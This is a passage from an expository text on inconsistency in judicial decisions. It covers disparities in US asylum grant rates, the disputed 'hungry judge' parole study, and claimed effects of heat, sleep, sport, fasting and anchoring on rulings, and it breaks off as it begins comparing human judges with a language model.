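The outlier test exaggerates the contrast between offices because it is stricter where grant rates are low. If the average is 15%, an officer who grants 23% of claims is an outlier. If the average is 72%, an officer can grant anything from 36% to 100% without being one. But this can't explain why 18% of officers were outliers in one office and 51% in another, since both offices had an average grant rate of 26% across the main countries.

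An office could also be consistent about one country and not another. In the office with an average grant rate of 72% for Chinese claims, only three of 42 officers were outliers on those claims, but officers' grant rates for Indian claims ranged from 3% to 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India or how many Indian applicants were lying.

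Immigration judges differed just as much. The table gives the lowest and highest grant rates for one nationality in each of the four largest courts, leaving out judges with fewer than 50 such cases. The last column is the difference between the two rates. If those two judges had the same mix of cases, they would disagree on at least that share of claims.

| Court and nationality | Court average | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Minimum disagreement |
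|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 67% | 5% | 96% | 91% |
| Miami, Colombians | 30% | 5% | 88% | 83% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 52% | 3% | 84% | 81% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 36% | 9% | 81% | 72% |

The two Miami judges would disagree on between 83% and 93% of Colombian claims. Each had decided more than 300 of them, so small samples can't explain the gap. These judges are the extremes of their courts, but half of all the Miami judges were outliers on Colombian claims.

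### Appeals

The Board of Immigration Appeals could correct some of the disparities between judges, but it kept no statistics on how its individual members voted. As a result, neither researchers nor the Board itself could tell whether one member ruled for asylum seekers ten times as often as another.

In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft cut the Board from 23 positions to 11 and let single members decide most appeals, often without giving reasons. According to Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, he removed the members who most disagreed with him ideologically. They found that the Board ruled for the applicant in 37% of asylum appeals in fiscal 2001, 13% the next year and 11% by 2005. The study can't show which rate was closer to correct. Some of the fall could reflect weaker appeals, but it was sudden and affected applicants from all 15 of the main countries.

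The federal courts of appeals can send a case back to the Board. In 2004 and 2005, the court based in Chicago did so in 36.1% of asylum cases, and the court in Richmond, Virginia, in 1.9%. Restricting the comparison to the 15 countries barely narrowed the gap. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within one office, because nobody assigns cases to regions at random. However, immigration judges in the two regions had granted similar shares of claims. The party of the appointing president mattered in one of the two circuits where the researchers counted individual votes. In the Sixth Circuit, Democratic appointees voted to send back 14.6% of cases and Republican appointees 9.3%. In the Third Circuit, both groups voted to send back 12%.

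### Judges' sex and earlier work

*Refugee Roulette* found that female immigration judges granted 53.8% of affirmative asylum claims, while male judges granted 37.3%. The women were more likely to have worked for charities and other non-governmental organisations and less likely to have worked in immigration enforcement, but work history did not explain the whole gap. Among judges who had never worked in enforcement, women granted 59.4% of claims and men 39.6%.

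Grant rates also fell with the time a judge had spent working for the immigration enforcement agencies.

| Years in immigration enforcement | Grant rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| 1–5 | 42.9% |
| 6–10 | 40.2% |
| 11 or more | 31.3% |

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that judges may absorb some of an agency's culture during long service there. People who are sceptical of asylum claims may also be more likely to choose such a career and stay in it. Judges who differ in sex or work history may therefore differ in other ways too, even when random assignment gives them similar cases.

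Neither finding has held up consistently. A 2008 GAO analysis covering the same years as *Refugee Roulette* found no association between judges' earlier work and their grant rates. For 2007 to 2014, GAO found that female judges granted defensive claims at 1.4 times the rate of male judges, but it found no clear difference for affirmative claims, where *Refugee Roulette* had found a large gap. Among asylum officers, men granted slightly more claims than women, 44% against 41%. Individual judges do seem to differ enormously, but a judge's biography is probably not a reliable way to predict their decisions.

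### What remains after statistical controls

GAO analysed 595,795 asylum applications that immigration courts completed between 1995 and 2014. It estimated how an average applicant's chances would vary with the judge, using a statistical model rather than relying mainly on random assignment. The model held constant the applicant's nationality and language, whether they had a lawyer or dependants, whether they applied within a year of arriving, and several facts about the judge and the court.

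From May 2007 to September 2014, the estimated chance of asylum ranged from 13% to 60% for affirmative claims and from 11% to 68% for defensive ones, depending on the judge. These ranges cover the middle 95% of the estimates, so they are not the result of one or two outlying judges. The range for affirmative claims had widened from 29 percentage points in the mid-1990s to 47.

The model omits an important factor, the strength of each claim, which the courts' records did not contain. Two Chinese applicants with lawyers and children look the same in the model even if one was tortured and the other invented a story. GAO also warned that some judges hear special dockets, such as children's cases. But *Refugee Roulette* also found very large differences between judges, and it relied mainly on random assignment to deal with differences in the strength of claims.

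The appointing president's party does not appear to explain much of this variation. After adjusting for other factors, GAO found no statistically significant difference in grant rates between judges appointed under Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama. By contrast, applicants with a lawyer won affirmative claims at 3.1 times the rate of those without one, though some of that gap may exist because lawyers choose stronger cases.

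### Reforms whose effect did not last

TRAC, the research centre whose sentencing data appeared in the previous section, has published individual immigration judges' asylum records since 2006. Its first report led Attorney General Alberto Gonzales to order a review, and the courts responded with more training, mentoring and supervision. The gaps between judges then narrowed somewhat, but TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (December 2016) found that they later widened again in 12 of 16 courts, with an average increase of 27% across all 16.

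| Court | Gap between highest and lowest judge, 2008–2010 | Gap, 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Newark | 32.2 points | 82.9 points |
| San Francisco | 60.1 | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| New York | 63.7 | 56.8 |
| Boston | 11.5 | 37.5 |
| Orlando | 33.1 | 18.7 |

Some of the increase may come from how the gap is measured. The second period is twice as long, so more judges could reach the minimum number of cases, which tends to widen the gap. But this is very unlikely to explain all of the increase in Newark, where the gap grew from 32 points to 83. TRAC suspects that pressure to clear a growing backlog left judges less time for training and for discussing hard cases, but does not claim to have proved this.

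The extremes also make a court look more divided than it usually is. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, from 2017, lists 21 San Francisco judges whose grant rates ran from 2.9% to 90.6%, but only two granted less than 47%. Across all pairs of these judges, the average gap in grant rates is 24 percentage points, so two judges drawn at random would disagree on at least about a quarter of claims. That is a serious problem, but much smaller than the 88-point range suggests.

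### San Francisco in 2025

TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that the gap between San Francisco judges' grant rates had grown to 92 percentage points. The strictest judge granted 4.8% of claims and the most generous granted 97.1%. If the two had received the same mix of cases, they would disagree on between 92.3% and 98.1% of them.

That condition may not hold. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) notes that courts increasingly assign particular judges to specialised dockets, so judges with the same standards can have different grant rates. Specialisation alone could produce a gap as large as San Francisco's only if it were nearly complete and the judges' dockets were very unequal in merit. But even a modest difference in dockets means 92.3% is no longer a guaranteed minimum.

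The figures also combine six years in which the national grant rate fell from over 50% to 19.2%, so a judge who decided most of their cases early would have a higher grant rate than an equally lenient judge who decided most of theirs late. That fall of about 30 points could explain part of the 92-point gap, but probably not all of it. A fairer test would compare judges with the same kind of docket in the same months. *Refugee Roulette* partly did this by comparing applicants of one nationality.

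### A different bench

Since then, the makeup of the bench has changed. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 immigration judges who resigned or were fired in fiscal 2025 and 2026, about 38% of the 735 in place at the end of fiscal 2024. Under President Biden, an average of 5% left each year. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 43% had been serving before President Trump returned to office.

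In June 2026 judges denied 94.1% of asylum claims, granted 5.5% (771 people), and gave the rest some other form of protection. One explanation is that the government removed judges who granted many claims. Schuettler (2025), in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*, reported that the New York judges fired on December 1, 2025 had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average, more than 20 percentage points above the court's average before Trump took office. This fits the pattern Satterthwaite found among removed judges nationally.

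But replacing judges can't be the whole explanation. TRAC identified 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by 33 percentage points on average. These judges may have faced weaker claims or more applicants in detention, followed stricter policies, or feared for their jobs. TRAC's figures don't separate these causes. If the government tended to remove judges who kept granting asylum, the 130 who stayed will also show a larger shift than the original bench would have.

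The grant rate had already fallen to 38.2% in August 2024, under Biden, and TRAC saw no break in the trend when the administration changed, so the dismissals do not explain the whole decline. But the later fall to 5.5% was much deeper, so the 2026 rate is not simply a continuation of the decline in Biden's last year.

The government describes the changes as a recovery. EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, announced in October that the courts had completed nearly 974,000 cases of all kinds in fiscal 2026, the most in their history. It had also hired a record number of permanent judges that year, more than 300, and had reduced the backlog by over 678,000 cases since January 2025. Its acting director, Sirce Owen, credited the staff with helping to restore "integrity, impartiality, and efficiency". The announcement describes the judges as committed to deciding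 cases "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly", but doesn't mention the dismissals. A smaller backlog benefits people who have waited years for a hearing, but the number of completed cases doesn't show that the decisions were right or impartial.

### Agreement when almost everyone loses

Uniformity is easy to achieve if nearly every claim fails. In a large court where judges have equal caseloads and grant a share m of claims overall, the average gap between two judges can be no larger than

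2m(1 − m)

The gap reaches this limit only if some judges grant every claim and the others grant none. The limit is 50 percentage points when judges grant half of all claims, and about 10 points (2 × 0.055 × 0.945) at the 5.5% grant rate of June 2026. At that rate, one unusual judge could still be far from the rest, but most judges' rates have to be close together.

Older data contain examples. Of the 48 courts in TRAC's 2016 report, 12 had a gap of less than 10 points between their highest and lowest judges. In seven of those 12, every judge denied more than 80% of claims. (Portland, Oregon, was an exception: its two judges differed by nine points while granting about half.)

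A smaller gap between judges' grant rates doesn't show that the judges have become more accurate. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants deserve asylum, and one judge grants 20 while another grants 40. Each makes at least ten mistakes. If both later grant only five, the gap disappears, but each now wrongly refuses at least 25 people. If only five of the 100 had deserved asylum, the gap would have shrunk by the same 20 points, but the change would have removed many wrongful grants.

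A small gap between judges' grant rates also doesn't mean that they agree about who should win. If two judges each granted 5.5% of claims at random, they would disagree on only about 10% of all claims, but each would have refused nearly 95% of the people the other accepted. Norris found a milder version of this among Canadian judges, who approved few refugee cases and often would have disagreed about which ones to approve.

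### Independence against consistency

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues are deeply troubled by their findings, but they oppose making judges more consistent by telling them what share of claims to grant. Nobody knows the correct share, and an office's average could be too high or too low. A quota would also adapt slowly when a country became more dangerous, and most countries produce too few claims to set one reliably. They prefer more careful hiring, better training and stronger, more independent appeals.

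The law professor Stephen Legomsky replied in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* with *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, which argued that the legal system should tolerate some inconsistency because the most effective remedies would threaten adjudicators' independence. The argument is particularly strong for immigration judges, who work for the same executive branch that argues for deportation. If the government can punish judges for departing from the average, it can also push the average in the direction it wants. A judge who expects to be fired for granting too many claims has a reason to refuse a deserving applicant, and all the judges may feel that pressure at once, in which case comparing them with one another would not reveal the problem.

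But independence helps an applicant only if it leads the judge to decide on the law and the evidence. A Colombian in Miami probably gained little from it when one judge granted 5% of such claims and another granted 88%. Legomsky's argument is a good reason to reject quotas and dismissals based on grant rates. It is a weaker objection to training, written reasons or review by several appeals judges, because none of these requires anyone to dictate the result.

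Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reported in 2007 that some refugee advocates might oppose any campaign for consistency, fearing that politicians would use it to impose uniformly lower grant rates. The fall in grants by 2026, whatever its cause, shows that this fear was reasonable. Judges can come to agree much more often without any sign that they are assessing applicants' evidence better.

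## Do hunger, heat and other irrelevant events change rulings?

Comparisons between judges treat each judge's habits as fairly stable, but a judge may also decide the same case differently on another day. This variation is called occasion noise. Researchers have tried to trace it to factors that should have no bearing on a ruling, such as the weather or the time since lunch. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) review experiments and court data and conclude that several factors outside the law influence judges. The most famous claim of this kind is that hungry judges are harsher.

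### The Israeli parole boards

That claim comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by two boards that handle about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Eight judges, with more than 22 years' experience on average, made the rulings on 50 days over ten months. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in the terms of their parole or imprisonment. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

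Prisoners at the start of a session had about a 65% chance of a favourable ruling. The rate then fell steadily to nearly zero and returned to about 65% after the break. These figures leave out the last 5% of the data from each session, because few sessions ran that long. If only the first 80% of cases are included, the drop is about 45 percentage points. Nearly half of the unfavourable rulings only postponed the decision, usually by about a month.

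Danziger and colleagues then controlled for the judge, the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to join, and the decline remained. When they included both the number of cases already heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases mattered. This hints that making decisions tired the judges more than the passage of time did, but the two measures rise together, so the data can't separate their effects well.

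They proposed mental depletion as the explanation, the theory that repeated decisions use up a limited mental resource. A depleted judge would choose the easier option, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings do seem to take more work. They took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written decisions were almost twice as long.

Danziger and colleagues put this forward cautiously. They had not measured the judges' mood or mental resources, and because the judges ate in every break, the researchers could not tell whether food or rest made the difference. The popular story about hunger is therefore more specific than their conclusion. When the researchers described three possible patterns to 16 board members, none picked the one in the data, and 15 said that the order of cases made no difference.

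### Were the early cases stronger?

The decline is evidence about judges only if prisoners heard early and late had equally good cases. Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think they did. The order depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, the lawyers waited where they could not see the hearings or the breaks, and the judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Prisoners heard at the start and end of sessions had similar criminal records. Those heard early had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have hurt their chances.

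Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this account in 2011, after interviewing people who took part in the hearings, including a judge. They learned that a board tries to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. About a third of the prisoners in their data had no lawyer, and these prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest (Chatziathanasiou, 2022, *Beware the Lure of Narratives*). The two researchers also suspected that lawyers with several clients present their strongest cases first.

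Legal representation alone can't explain the whole decline. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall by just 20 points, from 35% to 15%. That is still a large part of the 45-point drop, and the decline would be steeper if lawyers also put their best cases first.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they accounted for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou finds this reply vague because they did not report whether the decline became smaller. Danziger and colleagues also denied that the boards grouped cases by prison, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days.

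### A judge who never gets tired

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a perfectly consistent judge could produce much the same curve. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. In one version, favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, each with a standard deviation of two minutes. The judge had 60 minutes per session. If the next case looked too long for the time left, the judge took a break and heard it first in the next session.

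The table applies these assumptions to the next case in line.

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases heard now | Favourable share of cases put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% | – |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% | 63% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% | 48% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% | 39% |

With five minutes left, for example, 12% of the favourable cases would fit (0.36 × 0.12 = 4.3% of all cases), and 46% of the unfavourable ones would (0.64 × 0.46 = 29.4% of all cases). So only about 13% of the cases the judge can still hear are favourable. The cases that don't fit are disproportionately favourable, and they open the next session. The success rate therefore falls before the break and jumps after it, although the judge would have decided every case the same way at any hour.

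The way Danziger and colleagues plotted their data may have made the decline look steeper. A session with many quick refusals has room for more cases. According to the blog Mind Hacks, not every session had a twelfth case, and those that did tended to contain more refusals. Leaving out the last 5% of the data also steepened the curve in Glöckner's simulations.

This explanation requires someone to guess roughly how long the next case will take. The thickness of the file might be enough, but Danziger and colleagues say that the judge knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight who stops when time runs out. With the last 5% of cases omitted and a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow one another, the rate still fell, but only by about 15 points.

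He estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, but he doesn't claim it explains everything. His simulated sessions began with a success rate of about 45%, well below the actual 65%. The high rate at the start of the day is especially hard to explain by time management, because a judge would seldom carry a case over from the previous afternoon.

### Is the effect too large?

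A fall from 65% to 5% is enormous by the standards of psychology. The odds of success go from 0.65/0.35 to 0.05/0.95, which is a 35-fold reduction. Glöckner converts this odds ratio to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π = ln(35) × 0.55 ≈ 1.96

Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, notes that the effect is about as large as the height difference between Dutch men and women, which averages 13 centimetres. If hunger affected thinking that much, he argues, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45", and people would long ago have stopped driving or scheduling surgery before lunch. Laboratory evidence also casts doubt on such a large effect. When 23 laboratories jointly tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect size of just 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

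Lakens concludes that the finding should be dismissed unless someone can show how so large an effect could arise. This is a strong argument against hunger or depletion as the only cause, but a much weaker one against the pattern itself, because the order of cases and the timing of breaks can greatly change a success rate without any change in the judges' mental state. Judging all day may also be more tiring than a short laboratory task, but it would have to be extraordinarily more tiring to explain the difference between effect sizes of 0.04 and 1.96.

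### The original data again, and new data

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, used the original data to test the explanation that Danziger and colleagues had suggested. If granting a request takes more mental effort than refusing one, a judge who has just granted several should be more depleted and less likely to grant the next. Instead, each earlier favourable ruling in a session raised the odds of a favourable ruling by about 43%, while each later position in the session cut those odds by about a third.

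This counts against the depletion theory, but differences between judges could partly explain it. If some judges tire more slowly than others, their sessions will contain more favourable rulings both early and late, even if no ruling affects the next. Daljord and colleagues therefore let the pattern differ from judge to judge. One of the eight judges fitted all the theory's predictions, two clearly contradicted it, and the evidence on the other five was inconclusive. The judges could still have been tired in some more general way. But similar rulings would also come in runs if similar cases arrived together, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard believed.

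The best new evidence comes from *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). The four researchers, two of whom had worked on the original study, collected new data from the same setting, covering 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008, and analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests. The success rate again declined within sessions, but only from about 60% to about 30%, which is a d of about 0.7 by the same formula as before. After statistical adjustments, each place later in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, so a prisoner ten places later had a chance about 14 points lower.

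Meier and colleagues tested the earlier objections. Prisoners in the first three cases were indeed 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of only about three points, so legal representation explains little of the decline here. The decline also appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

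Glöckner's explanation also received little support. If judges put off long cases until after a break, the first cases in a session should take longer than the last ones, but Meier and colleagues found no clear difference. The decline was smaller but still substantial when they left out the last three cases of every session, and it barely changed when they left out the last five minutes.

That makes it likely that later prisoners did fare worse in these courts, but the reason is still in doubt. In 2011 the researchers wrote that lawyers' arrival times mostly determined the order of cases. The 2025 paper relies on officials who said the prison service set the order at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late. The researchers promised the courts not to distribute the data, so outsiders can't easily check the analysis.

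The paper's main result, that parole reduces reoffending, also raises a question. Meier and colleagues infer it from their finding that prisoners heard later were more likely to return to prison. Their estimates imply that parole cut the chance of returning by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the hearing order. For that to be true, at least 64% of these prisoners would have to return to prison if refused parole, but only 50% of all prisoners who served their full terms did.

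A simpler explanation would be that the prisoners heard later were worse risks in ways the records don't show. That would explain why fewer of them got parole and more returned to prison. The margin of error around the 64 points is very wide, so the true effect could be far smaller and quite believable. Meier and colleagues also have good evidence against hidden differences between prisoners. Of the prisoner characteristics they checked, only having a lawyer varied clearly with position, and hidden differences would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to explain the whole decline. Still, nobody has yet shown that hunger, or even tiredness, caused the pattern.

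### Heat, lost sleep and football

Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian studied 207,000 decisions by US immigration judges and reported in 2019 that favourable decisions fell by 6.55% when the day was 10°F hotter. If judges normally grant 20% of claims, that is a fall of about 1.3 percentage points.

The legal scholar Holger Spamann could not reproduce this result with a larger sample, as Chatziathanasiou reports. Heyes and Saberian replied, but even if their estimate is right for the years they studied, a general effect of heat on judges should appear in the larger sample too. The original evidence is also weaker than 207,000 decisions suggest, because judges in the same city have the same weather each day, so their rulings are not independent observations of heat.

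Clock changes raise the same difficulty, because most Americans lose an hour's sleep to them only once a year. Kyoungmin Cho, Christopher Barnes and Cristiano Guanara found in 2017 that US judges gave longer prison sentences just after the change to summer time. Spamann showed that the effect disappears when the analysis includes offenders who received no prison sentence.

Leaving those offenders out can mislead. Suppose that on a normal day a judge sentences eight serious offenders to 20 months each and two minor ones to five months each. The average prison sentence is 17 months. If the judge instead gives the two minor offenders probation, the average prison sentence rises to 20 months and the judge looks harsher, even though the average over all ten offenders has fallen to 16 months.

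Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) studied juvenile courts in Louisiana and found that judges gave longer sentences in the week after the state's leading college football team unexpectedly lost. Unexpected wins made no difference, and neither did losses in games expected to be close. This fits a theory that people react more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones. But a good team rarely loses unexpectedly, so the result depends on a small number of weeks, even if judges gave many sentences in them. The researchers also had to decide what counts as a surprise and how long disappointment lasts, and other reasonable choices might have given different results.

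### Fasting judges and the previous case

Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen (2023) studied roughly half a million criminal cases from Pakistan and India and found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the Ramadan fast was longer. This is the opposite of what one would expect if hunger made judges harsher, since observant Muslims neither eat nor drink between dawn and sunset during Ramadan. The length of the fast varies because Ramadan moves through the seasons and daylight depends on latitude, so the researchers could compare long fasts with short ones rather than just comparing Ramadan with other months.

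The sample is much larger than in the parole studies, but this isn't a clean test of hunger. Ramadan is also a time of prayer and charity, and a longer fast may have more religious meaning for judges as well as make them hungrier. Still, the result shows that we can't assume hunger makes judges harsher.

There is better evidence that a judge's previous decision affects the next one. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they had granted the one before. They found the same tendency to alternate among loan officers and baseball umpires. They attribute it mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. A judge who has just granted a claim may expect the next one to be weaker and so view it more sceptically.

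The main difficulty in testing this is that judges have lenient and strict periods, which make similar decisions cluster together and could hide a tendency to alternate. The slides *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning* describe a way to deal with this, which is to compare applicants whose judge had granted the same number of the last five claims, using only decisions made soon after the previous one. Suppose two applicants' judges have each granted two of the last five claims, but only one granted the most recent. If the applicant who follows a grant does worse, a lenient or strict period is unlikely to be the reason.

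Asylum judges therefore tended to alternate, while the parole judges' rulings came in runs. Both results could be right, because the alternation in asylum cases is small and clusters of similar cases could easily outweigh it on a parole board. Order effects differ between courts in other ways too. Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ori Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges were less likely to grant the day's earlier claims, the reverse of the parole board pattern.

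### Anchors

An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards itself. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) tested whether even an obviously meaningless anchor could affect a sentence. They gave German legal professionals a shoplifter's case file and had them roll a pair of dice to determine the sentence the prosecutor demanded. The dice were loaded, so the total was always three or nine. Those who rolled three gave the shoplifter an average of a little over five months on probation, and those who rolled nine gave nearly eight.

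Participants received their dice at random, so there is no concern here that the stronger cases came first. They also knew that the number came from dice, and it contained no information about the case. In a real court, a prosecutor's demand may contain information, because the prosecutor has studied the case, so a judge who takes it into account isn't necessarily making a mistake.

The experiment is as artificial as the sentencing studies with invented offenders, and people with little information and nothing at stake may be more easily influenced by an irrelevant number. But many researchers have run anchoring experiments on legal decisions, and Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues found an overall effect when they pooled them in a 2021 meta-analysis. That is stronger support than any single experiment could give, although a meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if experiments that found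 nothing were never published.

### Why striking effects tend to shrink

A researcher with court records can test almost any event in a judge's life. Besides football and temperature, Meier and colleagues list studies of terrorist attacks, of defendants' birthdays, and of whether the judge and the defendant share a first initial. Suppose that researchers test 20 events, none of which has any effect, and count a result as significant if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The probability that at least one test succeeds is

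1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If journals publish only the one significant result, readers have no way of knowing about the other 19. The same thing can happen within a single study. A researcher might try several definitions of a hot day, measure severity by the length of the sentence or by the chance of prison, and report only the version that gave a significant result. This needn't be dishonest, since each choice can seem sensible when the researcher makes it.

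Selective publication also exaggerates real effects. Suppose judges imprison about half of all defendants, and some event truly raises the rate by three percentage points. A study with 500 cases in each group has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so only an estimate of at least 6.2 points, more than twice the true effect, would be significant. With 500,000 cases in each group, the standard error is 0.1 points, so an accurate estimate would be significant.

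Elliott Ash and colleagues collected more than five million Indian criminal case records from 2010 to 2018 to test whether judges favour defendants of their own gender or religion. Courts had assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare defendants whose judge shared their gender or religion with those whose judge did not. Several smaller studies in other countries had found substantial bias of this kind. Ash and colleagues found almost none on average, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects much smaller than most of those in the earlier studies. They did find limited bias in some situations that draw attention to identity, including a small religious bias during Ramadan.

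This near-null result doesn't prove the earlier studies wrong, because India's courts could differ from the others. An average close to zero could also hide some judges who favour their own group and others who are harder on it. But the contrast with the earlier studies is what we would expect if journals had mostly published small studies that happened to find large effects. Journals may have selected the studies of weather, sleep and sport in the same way, especially those whose results depend on a few unusual days.

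### Which claims have held up best

The table ranks the claims from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgment, and the middle places are the least certain.

| Claim | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant numbers shift sentences | Many experiments with random assignment | Invented cases |
| Asylum judges tend to alternate their decisions | Large sample, and the same tendency in two other professions | Small effect |
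| Prisoners heard later in a session get parole less often | The pattern returned in new data | It was about half as large, and its cause is unknown |
| Longer Ramadan fasts make Muslim judges more lenient | About half a million cases | Religious observance may explain it, not hunger |
| Surprise football defeats lead to longer sentences | Fits a theory about bad surprises | Few such defeats, and one team |
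| Lost sleep leads to longer sentences | Longer prison terms after the clock change | Disappears when offenders who avoid prison count too |
| Heat makes asylum judges harsher | 207,000 decisions | Disappears in a larger sample |

The claim that hunger makes judges harsher would rank among the least well supported. The parole studies did not separate the effects of hunger from those of rest, and the evidence from Ramadan suggests that fasting makes judges more lenient.

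The claims at the top all concern parts of the judge's work, such as a number in the file or the previous case, while those at the bottom concern events outside the court. This makes sense, because a judge setting a sentence has to start from some number, and the prosecutor's demand is an obvious candidate, whereas last Saturday's football score could affect the sentence only through the judge's mood. Even the better-supported effects can be small compared with the differences between judges. The previous decision changes an asylum applicant's chances by about three percentage points, while the grant rates of two San Francisco judges in TRAC's 2017 data differed by 24 points on average.

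Individual judges may still be inconsistent from day to day. These studies test only a few causes that researchers thought of and could measure, and occasion noise could come from dozens of small influences that nobody records. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* suggests that irrelevant factors matter more when a judge has only weak preferences about the legally relevant facts. If so, averages over all cases will understate how much these factors affect close cases.

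### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

By October 2021 the parole study had 1,415 citations on Google Scholar, according to Chatziathanasiou. He found it particularly popular in writing about AI in law, where authors use it to answer the worry that algorithms may be biased. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, argued in 2017 that this worry overlooks how biased people are, and mentioned hunger before lunch and the results of the local football team.

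Chatziathanasiou objects that this distorts the comparison. Software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can disadvantage a racial group without using race, by relying on facts correlated with it. The company that sells the software may keep its workings secret, and judges may trust its advice too much, even after a warning. Someone deciding whether to accept these risks needs an accurate picture of how badly judges perform without the software. He uses the term "problem gerrymandering" for choosing evidence so that the problem seems to call for the solution one already favours. He argues that if Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem.

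He also worries about trust in the courts, which judges need in order to stay independent. The German far-right party Alternative für Deutschland has already cited the study to call for putting judges on a diet so that they would be tougher on criminals.

Chatziathanasiou goes further and concludes from the evidence he discusses that there is no hungry-judge effect. He wrote before the 2025 replication, and his conclusion now looks too strong if it means that the order of cases made no difference. But his argument that the decline is no reason to replace judges with software still holds. If tiredness causes the decline, parole boards could give judges more breaks, as Meier and colleagues suggest. If the order in which cases arrive causes it, prisoners are not losing parole because of when the judge eats.

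He accepts that judges can be biased and that software might help them. But the differences between judges in sentencing and asylum decisions are better evidence for that argument, because they are large and researchers have found them repeatedly in courts that assign cases at random.

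## Human judges and language models given the same cases

The parole study measured only people, though it is often used to argue for AI. To find out whether a language model would judge better, researchers have to give people and the model the same case. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have made this comparison twice. Each time, they used an OpenAI model to repeat an experiment that other scholars had run on US federal judges.

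### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower chamber had convicted the defendant of aiding and abetting war crimes. The tribunal's statute punishes aiding and abetting but doesn't define it. The judges read both sides' briefs, the agreed facts, the trial judgment, the statute and one earlier decision. They then upheld or reversed the conviction and wrote a short explanation.

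Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or, more weakly, reversing it. The defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful Serb nationalist, a difference that has no bearing on whether he committed the crime. The table shows how two imaginary judges would decide the four versions, one who cares only about precedent and one who cares only about sympathy for the defendant.

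| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judge who follows precedent | Judge who follows sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | Upholds | Upholds |
| Upholding | Sympathetic | Upholds | Reverses |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | Reverses | Upholds |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | Reverses | Reverses |

The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the sympathetic one's, by 45 percentage points, while precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that precedent would have the stronger effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's character.

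*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools. The students' decisions followed precedent and not sympathy, the opposite of the judges' decisions. The two groups also read the documents in different patterns and gave different reasons.

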